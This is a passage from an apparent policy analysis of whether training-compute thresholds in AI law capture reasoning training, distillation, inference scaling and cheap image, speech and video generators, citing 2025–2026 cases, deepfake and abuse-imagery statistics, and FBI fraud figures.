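The extra training also took a lot of compute. A Cursor vice president said that about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model had needed. Its next model, Composer 2.5, started from the same base, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the company's own share at 85%. The total is then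 the base compute divided by 0.15, or 6.7 times the base. This exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP if Kimi K2.5 took more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly the compute needed to train a model with 32 billion active parameters on 8 trillion tokens. Developers usually train models of this class on more text than that, so Composer 2.5's total training compute is probably above the threshold. Composer 2.5 shows how much people can do with a downloaded model, but it is a poor example of doing so without a large training run.

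### Training a model to reason

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model problems instead of examples to copy. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. Cursor weights each attempt by a simple rule:

weight of an attempt = its score − average score of all attempts at that problem

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If two attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

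The first results, from 2024 and early 2025, showed large gains. A 2025 essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. The essay estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and the essay leaves some doubt about whether o1 was built on GPT-4o. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 think for longer on each question.

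R1-Zero is a cleaner case because DeepSeek described how it trained the model. Its score on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Model and base | Further training, as a share of the base model's compute | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 on GPT-4o (2024) | Probably under 10% | GPQA Diamond | 48% | 77% |
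| R1-Zero on DeepSeek-V3 (2025) | About 20% | AIME 2024 mathematics | 10% | 71% |
| Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 (2026) | About 300% | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47% | 62% |
| Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5 (2026) | About 570% | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47% | 69% |

The Composer rows include continued pre-training as well as reinforcement learning, and the tests differ, so the table doesn't show how much compute each point of improvement takes. It does suggest that the gains requiring little compute came first. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had had little or no reasoning training, whereas most leading open-weight models have now had a lot. A drafter shouldn't expect another 5% or 10% of compute to produce a second jump like o1's. Developers have had to use much more compute to make further gains. The essay reports that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four-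 or fivefold a year for pre-training.

Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread over several sites than pre-training, which weakens the argument that a large run is easy to detect. Much of the work is generating attempts, and the machines that do this need only occasional copies of the updated weights. Cursor generated attempts in clusters across the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. It sent them only the changes to the weights, which compressed to a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model.

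### Whether the gains run out

Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. To test this, they compare a model's average score with its best-of-K score, the share of problems it solves at least once in K attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises the 5% to 60%, the average score rises sharply, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts hardly changes. On this view, post-training makes existing skills more reliable, while new skills require a better base model. The weighting rule gives one reason to expect this, since a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails.

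Cursor, by contrast, found that Composer 2's average and best-of-K scores both rose during training, which the company takes as a sign that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. This is some evidence against the pessimistic view, but it is not conclusive, because a test with only a handful of attempts would probably miss a solution that the base model finds once in ten thousand. A regulator may not need to resolve this question, because a model that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts is useless for most purposes, and training it to succeed half the time creates a practical capability.

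Better base models still help. Cursor's researchers gave copies of a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of continued pre-training on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that were better at predicting code before reinforcement learning scored higher after it. Cursor's plans also suggest that better base models help, since it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, when it could have kept building on Kimi.

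If a limit froze the size of base models, performance on tasks with checkable answers would probably keep improving for some time, at a rising cost. How long that could last is unknown, because nobody has had to stop scaling base models.

### Distillation

A developer can avoid much of the trial and error of improving a model by training it to imitate a stronger one that someone else has built. With full access to the stronger model (the teacher), the developer can train the weaker one (the student) to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. A customer who can use the teacher only through a service usually gets just its text, and trains the student on that text like any other data.

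The student's run can be tiny. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that around 4 billion tokens can be enough. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on that much text once takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

Using R1, with its 37 billion active parameters, to write the text takes about 3 × 10^20 more, at two operations per parameter per token. The two together come to less than a three-thousandth of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch estimates for R1 itself. Epoch's figures also show what a student loses as it gets smaller:

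| Model | AIME mathematics | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On the easier mathematics test, even the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score, but on the harder one it loses almost two thirds. Estimates of how much pre-training compute distillation can replace therefore depend heavily on the test. Epoch found that distillation replaced several times the pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond, but hundreds of times or more on MATH. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed by several times, but less than tenfold. Its evidence includes Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size while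 using a sixth as many training tokens. Olmo 3's developers combined distillation with other methods, so Epoch treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound.

Distillation has limits besides size. Distilled models tend to do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse at recalling facts. Reasoning across many kinds of task still seems to require the student to learn from its own trial and error. Distillation also requires a stronger teacher, whose owner can keep it private or sell access only to selected customers. If a cap stopped anyone from training stronger models, distillation could still spread the abilities of the best existing ones, but there would be no better model to copy.

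### Kimi K3 and the skills it may not have copied

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, may show another limit. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes report that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2. But it did not achieve full control with any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest American models did so with an average of 20.

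The institutes also gave K3 the simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They call the assessment preliminary because they could run only some of their tests. They had also switched off the American models' external safeguards, so the comparison is with what those models can do. The public versions would have refused some of the work.

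The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests an explanation for K3's uneven abilities. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, those answers would have taught it general knowledge and programming but included few examples of advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. A closed developer's filters would then protect against copying of the blocked skills as well as direct misuse.

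The idea fits the results, but nobody has tested it. K3 might trail only because Moonshot put little effort into this skill, and the institutes' figures are also consistent with the usual lag of several months. Whatever the cause, a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.3, followed within weeks.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

The suspicion that K3 copied Claude arose from a dispute that had been growing all year. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the requests concentrated on programming, tool use and long reasoning. Even Keel News (2026) reports that OpenAI made similar accusations. Epoch estimates that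 MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as were enough to distil R1.

Anthropic sells a competing product and supports export controls on chips, and it used the episode to argue for those controls. It said that distillation makes Chinese laboratories look less dependent on American technology than they are, and that distilling on this scale itself requires advanced chips.

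The US government took up the complaint in April, when a White House memo accused actors "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, without naming companies. In July, according to CyberScoop, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models and had used Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that there was no evidence for the accusations and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases.

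The timing is inconclusive. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared, too short to train a model of that size from scratch but possibly long enough to collect data for a final stage of training. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

American officials have tried to distinguish copying from openness. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios defending "legitimate" distillation as vital to open innovation, the same week he accused Moonshot. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither put the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it. Anthropic meanwhile added technical protections that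 make it harder to extract Claude's reasoning.

In November the government restricted access to advanced chips instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence for these chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Chinese laboratories had been renting such chips abroad.

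Early signs suggest that these measures slow developers down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the companies. One of them said that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. If these accounts are right, closed developers can partly block distillation, and chip restrictions affect the other routes too. Neither measure can undo what laboratories have already copied, though, and Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says it performs like models three or four times that size.

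### Spending more on each use

Extra inference compute can partly replace training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research that found ten times as much inference compute often worth between three and ten times as much pre-training. He offers a rule of thumb:

effective training compute = training compute × (inference multiple)^0.7

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the compute it would use for a single quick answer would match one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

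The gain from running a model with more computing power varied widely in 2026 measurements. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle hacking tasks more than three times as long when given five times as many tokens. On a harder version of CursorBench, GPT-5.5 gained only five points, from 59% to 64%, when Cursor raised it from medium to its highest effort. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with checkable answers and on work that takes people a long time. He also warns that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more computing power adds nothing, and that raising the plateau takes further research.

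The other drawback is that every answer requires the extra compute again. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has 100 billion active parameters and writes 5,000 tokens for an ordinary answer, which takes 10^15 FLOP. An answer that uses a hundred times as much compute takes 10^17 FLOP and, by Ord's rule, matches one from a model trained with about 25 times as much compute. Training that larger model would take an extra 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as 2.4 billion of the long answers. A service with hundreds of millions of users produces that many answers in days or weeks, so its owner would do better to train the larger model. A small group that needs a thousand long answers uses only 10^20 FLOP, about four days' work for a single A100 at its rated speed.

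Extra inference thus suits a few users with valuable problems, who are also the hardest to constrain with a training limit. It does less to make a capability widely available. Ord concludes that open-weight models become less attractive, and less dangerous, if their users must pay for vast amounts of inference to get the best performance.

Better tools can raise performance without extra training. The essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind authors gives the example of Claude Code, which connects Claude to a programmer's files and software and makes it a much more capable assistant. Building such tools is mostly engineering work, and a better tool can improve every model connected to it.

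### What the totals include and what they miss

Consider a base model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP that then receives 5% further training:

10^25 + 0.05 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

The extra 5 × 10^23 operations would take about 260 A100s ten weeks at their rated speed, compared with about 5,300 A100s for the base model. If the original developer does the extra training, the model's total training compute passes the European threshold but remains far below the American ones.

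Under European law, however, another company that downloads the model and does the same work becomes responsible for a new model only if its modification uses more than about a third of the original compute. That threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP here, and the extra 5% is less than a sixth of it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the compute. This is an observation from legal practice rather than a measurement, but the results for o1 and R1-Zero are consistent with it. The Commission expected few modifications to exceed one-third of the original compute, though Composer 2 used about nine times that share.

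How much the 5% adds depends on how much reasoning training the base model has already had. If it has had none, the five- to twentyfold range that Heim and Koessler cite would make it equivalent to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If it has already had a lot, the gain will be much smaller. A drafter also cannot multiply this range by the gain from extra inference, because reasoning training works largely by teaching a model to make good use of longer answers.

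Suppose the 5% consists of training on answers from a closed model that took 10^26 FLOP to build. The student's total is still close to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, because it omits the teacher's larger run, even though much of what the student learned came from that run. The essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind authors lists several such omissions.

| Use of computing power | Does the model's official total include it? |
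|---|---|
| Pre-training, and fine-tuning or reasoning training by the same developer | Yes |
| Generating artificial training data | Yes in the EU; no under the revoked US order |
| Training the teacher | No |
| Building reward models, which score attempts that a simple program can't check | No |
| Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and tools during use | No |

Some of the omitted amounts of compute are large. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. Other amounts are hard to define. Kimi K2's developers used models to write whole practice environments, with tasks, tools and marking schemes, and current rules don't clearly specify how much of the compute for this belongs in the total.

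The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but keep it as the most suitable measure for now. Epoch AI and its co-authors similarly defend it because they expect the newest capabilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute, so regulators can still use it to decide which models to examine first. Training compute is a much less reliable guide to how capable someone can make an existing model that is below the compute threshold.

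## Estimating the cost of image and speech models against the legal thresholds

Image generators and speech synthesisers are the usual examples of models that didn't need a large training run. Their developers often report which chips they used and for how long, even when they don't give a FLOP figure, so readers can estimate how far such a model falls below a legal threshold.

### How developers train these models

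An image generator learns from pictures with captions. For each picture, the training program mixes in a random amount of noise (meaningless speckle) and shows the model the mixture and the caption. In flow matching, the method behind most of the models below, the mixture is

x = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The model has to estimate the difference, noise − picture. Once it can do that reliably, it can start from pure noise and a user's caption and subtract its estimate in small steps until a new picture remains.

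Working on every pixel would be slow, so a separate program compresses the picture first. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* (2022), from the first Stable Diffusion model's developers at CompVis, gives the proportions. Compression reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, or 48 times fewer. Newer models cut the compressed picture into patches, which serve as tokens do in a language model. Sehwag, Kong and colleagues explain in *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024) that training compute is roughly proportional to the number of pictures processed, the number of parameters and the number of patches per picture. The number of pictures times the number of patches per picture is the D in C = 6 × N × D, so the earlier formula still works.

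A speech synthesiser learns from recordings with transcripts. In one common design, a separate program turns the sound into a stream of codes, which count as tokens, and the model learns to produce the right codes for a given text and voice.

These models need less compute than language models because they have fewer parameters (N) and train on less data (D). The image generator in Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) has 3.8 billion parameters and, judging by its batch sizes, processed about 2.5 trillion patches. The language model in the earlier worked example had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it had 18 times the parameters, six times the data and about 110 times the compute. An image generator can be small because it has one task and doesn't have to write programs or answer questions about law. It also gets most of its understanding of the caption from a language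 model that somebody else has already trained.

### Converting hardware time to FLOP

When a developer reports chips and hours, the conversion is

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their rated peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. An A100 has a rated peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

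CompVis trained the first Stable Diffusion model on 256 A100s for a total of 150,000 chip-hours, or about 24 days, at a cost of about $600,000. At 30% utilisation, that gives

150,000 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP

This estimate is about 200 times below the European threshold of 10^25 and 2,000 times below the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. The 30% utilisation is an assumption, but even at 100% the total would be 1.7 × 10^23, still 59 times below the European threshold.

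The Lens model can be used to check the assumption of 30% utilisation, because its developers published enough to estimate the compute in both ways. They used 192,000 A100-hours, which at 30% utilisation comes to 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while the formula 6 × N × D gives 5.7 × 10^22. The formula probably overstates the compute, since Lens sends text and image tokens through separate sets of weights, so the true utilisation was probably below 30%. Lower utilisation would put the model even further below the thresholds.

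For speech, a made-up example shows the scale. Suppose a synthesiser has 500 million parameters, and its developer has 100,000 hours of recordings, turns each second into 50 codes and goes through the collection ten times. That makes 1.8 × 10^11 codes, and

6 × (5 × 10^8) × (1.8 × 10^11) = 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP

The developer could multiply the parameters, recordings and training passes by ten each and still be 18 times below the European threshold. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, it found none that generate audio.

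### Documented training costs

The same conversion works for newer models. Sehwag and colleagues set out to train an image generator as cheaply as they could on one rented machine with eight H100s. In *Asuka-FM*, Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues (2026) used a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025), like *Lens*, describes an image generator meant to compete with the best.

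Papers also report the hardware time used to train three video generators. *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024) gives the figure for Open-Sora 1.2, an early open-weight model, and the Open-Sora Team's *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) gives the figure for that model's successor. Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024) describes a much larger model with 30 billion parameters, and *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) lists its training time as a million H100 hours.

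| Model | Makes | Hardware time | Cost of the run | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below the EU line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 (2022) | Images | 150,000 A100-hours | About $600,000 | 5.1 × 10^22 | 200 |
| Sehwag and colleagues (2024) | Images | 500 H100-hours | $1,890 | 5.3 × 10^20 | 19,000 |
| Z-Image (2025) | Images | 314,000 H800-hours | $628,000 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 30 |
| Lens (2026) | Images | 192,000 A100-hours | Not stated | 6.5 × 10^22 | 150 |
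| Asuka-FM (2026) | Images | 161 RTX 4090-hours | $53 | 6.6 × 10^19 | 150,000 |
| Made-up example | Speech | 500 H100-hours | About $1,500 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 19,000 |
| Open-Sora 1.2 (2024) | Video | 35,000 H100-hours | Not stated | 3.7 × 10^22 | 270 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 (2025) | Video | 100,000 H200-hours | $200,000 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 90 |
| Movie Gen (2024) | Video | About 1,000,000 H100-hours | Not stated | 10^24 to just under 10^25 | 1 to 9 |

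The compute figures assume 30% utilisation, except for Asuka-FM, whose developers measured theirs. For the American thresholds, the values in the last column are ten times larger. The dollar figures are rental prices for one successful run and exclude salaries, data and failed attempts.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than this. Developers of general-purpose models have some duties, such as documentation, even below the systemic-risk line. Z-Image, and possibly Open-Sora 2.0, would exceed 10^23 FLOP, but the first Stable Diffusion model would not.

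The cheapest runs don't produce the best models. Rodrigo González and colleagues report that their $53 model scored 0.61 on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects with the right colours and positions. SDXL, a 2023 successor to Stable Diffusion with more than ten times as many parameters, scored 0.41, and the best general-purpose open model in their comparison, which cost about $380,000 to train, scored 0.84. GenEval doesn't measure whether a picture would pass for a photograph, and the $53 model makes pictures only 512 pixels across. The model shows how little it costs to train a working image generator, but it is weak evidence about the cost of training one that makes convincing fakes.

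Z-Image is better evidence on that point. Its developers present photorealism as its main strength and report that it matches or beats leading competitors in several respects. They have published the weights, and the faster version runs on a consumer graphics card. The ability to generate realistic still images is therefore *out* under the earlier classification, and training Z-Image took about a thirtieth of the compute at the European threshold.

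### What the cheap models borrow

Several of these totals are low partly because the developers reused existing models and their outputs. Rodrigo González and colleagues took their compression program from Flux, a family of image generators from the German company Black Forest Labs, and their text encoder from a ready-made language model. They also used captions generated by another model and some training pictures from other image generators. Sehwag and colleagues also found that adding synthetic pictures improved their results considerably.

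Open-Sora 2.0 started from a complete Flux model with 11 billion parameters, and its $200,000 training cost does not include training Flux. Rodrigo González and colleagues estimate that training Flux took more than 100,000 H100-hours. Adding this minimum roughly doubles Open-Sora 2.0's compute to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is one-fiftieth of the European threshold.

The missing amount may be larger for Lens. Its developers had GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, write captions averaging 109 words for 800 million pictures, and they left this out of the total. OpenAI has not published the model's size. If it uses 100 billion parameters for each token and handles about 1,150 tokens per picture, the captions took

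2 × 10^11 × 1,150 × (8 × 10^8) ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

which is almost three times the compute for training Lens itself. The sum would still be 40 times below the European line, but much of this cheap model's quality would then depend on an expensive general one. Z-Image's developers say they did not train on other models' outputs, and their run took about five times as much compute as Lens.

Because of this borrowing, a limit on large general models would also affect small specialised ones somewhat, by restricting the supply of better captions and text encoders. It would not take away those that already exist, such as GPT-OSS, the open-weight language model that reads the captions for Lens.

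### Where the cost is rising

Training on video takes much more compute than training on still images. In Movie Gen, a clip of 11 to 16 seconds becomes about 73,000 tokens, 32 times as many as a single frame. The model also compares every token in a clip with every other, so the compute for that step grows with the square of the clip's length. The Open-Sora team found that training on 768-pixel clips was 40 times slower than training on 256-pixel clips.

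Estimates of the compute used to train Meta's Movie Gen vary. A million H100-hours at 30% utilisation comes to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The number of clips and images Meta reports implies about 9 trillion tokens, which gives 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP under the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. But this formula omits the comparisons between tokens, which at Movie Gen's clip length take more arithmetic than everything the formula includes. Adding them raises the estimate to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at slightly under 10^25 FLOP.

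The leading closed video models have probably passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 as above it, and says it can't rule out that two Chinese models, Kling and Seedance, are too. It inferred this from the quality of the videos and the developers' resources, because the companies have not published training details. Epoch AI's separate estimate for a later version of Sora runs from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, so nobody outside OpenAI can be sure whether that model passed the threshold. Both estimates are more than a year old, and newer video models may well have used more compute.

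Still-image generation is moving in the same direction, partly because it is being built into general models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI found no image generator above 10^25 FLOP, and some near the top of the rankings came from companies too small to have trained a model that large. But OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, a general model that Epoch AI puts at 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Open-weight image models have also grown, and *Z-Image* lists rivals with 20, 32 and 80 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on as many patches as Lens would take about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or one-twentieth of the European threshold.

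Speech models and most image models therefore take too little compute to train for the thresholds to cover them, but this is only partly true of video models. A cap at 10^25 FLOP could hold back better video models than today's, but it could not take Open-Sora 2.0 out of circulation, because anyone can already download it. Human judges rated that model about as highly as leading commercial models of early 2025.

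Video models are also expensive to run. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that commercial services will produce between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026, and that training accounts for only about a third of the resulting emissions. A company can withdraw its video service, as OpenAI did with Sora in 2026.

### Deepfake models on hosting sites

Deepfakes are synthetic pictures, videos or recordings of real people that look or sound authentic. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) has the best measurement of how widely people share the tools for making them. It covers fine-tuned versions, or variants, of image generators on two hosting sites, Civitai and Hugging Face.

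The researchers collected every variant on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024, there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. An initial check suggested that almost all were for making realistic pictures of a particular person. The researchers then took 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from both sites and labelled them by hand, using names and descriptions. About 2,080 depicted an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. Some were not public figures in the usual sense, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

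The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they measured availability rather than harm. A download may lead to no pictures or to thousands. Uploaders also have reasons to hide sexual purposes from the sites, and the study could not see variants that people share privately. It found no description indicating that the person depicted had agreed.

Most of these variants are small add-ons to a released model, of the LoRA type described earlier. Hawkins and colleagues report that making one can take as little as 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Even at its full rated speed, an RTX 4090 would perform only 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP in that time, and the European threshold is almost 70 million times higher. The deepfake problem on these sites therefore mainly illustrates the first two premises of the containment argument, that released models stay available and that people can adapt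 them with little compute. Training an image generator from scratch also takes little compute, but this matters less because almost nobody who makes a variant needs to do it.

Better base models seem to contribute to the spread of deepfakes. Uploads of celebrity variants jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. In the hand-labelled sample, 29% of Flux variants depicted a real person, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion variants. Civitai was growing anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the jump. If it did, a rule that delayed the release of Flux might have slowed that spread for a while. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not have delayed the release, since training Flux would have had to take more than nine million H100-hours at 30% utilisation to reach it.

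### Abuse imagery and fraud

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, has monitored AI-generated material since 2023. Its analysts found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, a more than 260-fold increase, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos together, 14% more than the year before. If that total includes all the videos, the number of still images fell by about a third.

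A third count, of reports containing AI-generated material, rose from 193 to 491, or by 154%, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can cover many files. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds in 2025, so about one in 640 contained AI material. All these figures depend on where analysts looked, and none measures how much material exists.

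The severity figures are less sensitive to that problem. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* reports that 65% of the AI-generated videos fell into the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the foundation saw in 2025. The figures do not identify which models offenders used, but they suggest that offenders had access to video tools good enough for this purpose by 2025.

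For fraud, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, out of nearly $21 billion lost to cyber-enabled crime. The breakdown doesn't support the common practice of quoting the $893 million as the cost of deepfakes and voice cloning. The table below combines overall losses by crime type from the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3) with the AI-related losses in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*.

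| Type of fraud | All losses, 2025 | Losses with a confirmed link to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | More than $30 million | 1% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Distress scams with a cloned voice | Not stated | More than $5 million | – |
| All types | Nearly $21 billion | $893 million | 4% |

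In a distress scam, a caller imitates a family member in trouble and asks for money right away. Confirmed losses from these scams are just over $5 million, well under 1% of total AI-related losses. Criminals also use voice cloning in business email compromise, where they pose as a manager or supplier, but the loss figure for that crime also includes scams that use AI-written emails. Much of the rest may involve text from language models, such as false profiles and scripted conversations.

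The FBI warns that the AI figures may be too low, because many victims can't tell that a voice or a picture was synthetic. Good voice clones are probably the hardest for victims to recognize. With only one year of data, there is no official trend yet.

### Whether the thresholds were ever meant to reach these models

One objection to compute thresholds is that they fail because people can build harmful media generators for a few thousand dollars. Defenders of thresholds accept the costs but argue that a rule fails only if it doesn't do what it was written to do, and those who proposed compute thresholds were concerned with large-scale risks from general models.

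The record supports the defenders. Sastry and colleagues openly left narrow, low-compute models to other measures, and the European threshold is meant to pick out "systemic risk". The defenders also have a reason for leaving media generators out. A threshold is useful for general models because nobody knows before testing what a larger one will be able to do. An image generator's worrying ability is known from the start, so notifying a regulator of the training run would tell it little. Whether a particular picture does harm depends on whom it shows, whether that person agreed and what someone does with it.

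Lowering the threshold would not help either. A threshold that covered the model of Sehwag and colleagues would have to be about 19,000 times lower than the European one, and would apply to a large share of university research. A regulator could cover Asuka-FM only by knowing what people do with single graphics cards at home. The case for regulating compute depends on large training runs being expensive, visible and concentrated in a few places, but the runs that produced these models were none of these. A lower threshold would also still miss the fine-tuned variants, which account for most of the problem that Hawkins and colleagues measured.

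The reply defeats the objection as a criticism of thresholds on general models. But anyone who relies on it can no longer give fake pictures and voices as a reason for a training limit. Some advocates have come close to giving that reason. The 2023 open letter asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth, but the pause it proposed would not have affected Stable Diffusion, which had been released seven months earlier.

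Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint that a pause does nothing about present harms also partly holds, since pointing out that thresholds were designed for something else doesn't answer it. How much attention each kind of harm deserves depends on how likely and severe the large-scale risks are, which can't be determined from training costs. It also depends on the extent of present harm, and the official counts are too incomplete to establish that.

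The reply also depends on the assumption that misuse of a cheap, specialised model harms one person or company at a time, so that other laws can deal with the people responsible. That is reasonable for image and speech models, but it would not be for a small model that could help someone design a pathogen.

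## Checking biological models, where little computing power may still carry high risk

Like image generators, most models trained on protein or genome sequences take little computing power to train, but people fear far greater harm from them. They are also among the most useful AI models in science, so a careless restriction would seriously harm research.

Sastry and colleagues, who make the case for regulating compute, give conflicting advice about biological models. They would reserve compute controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, and a pandemic clearly qualifies. But they would leave specialised models that need little compute to other policies. Their example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, which outperformed people with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

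### What biological models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. The order of the letters largely determines how the protein folds, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. DNA, which holds the instructions for making proteins, is written with four letters.

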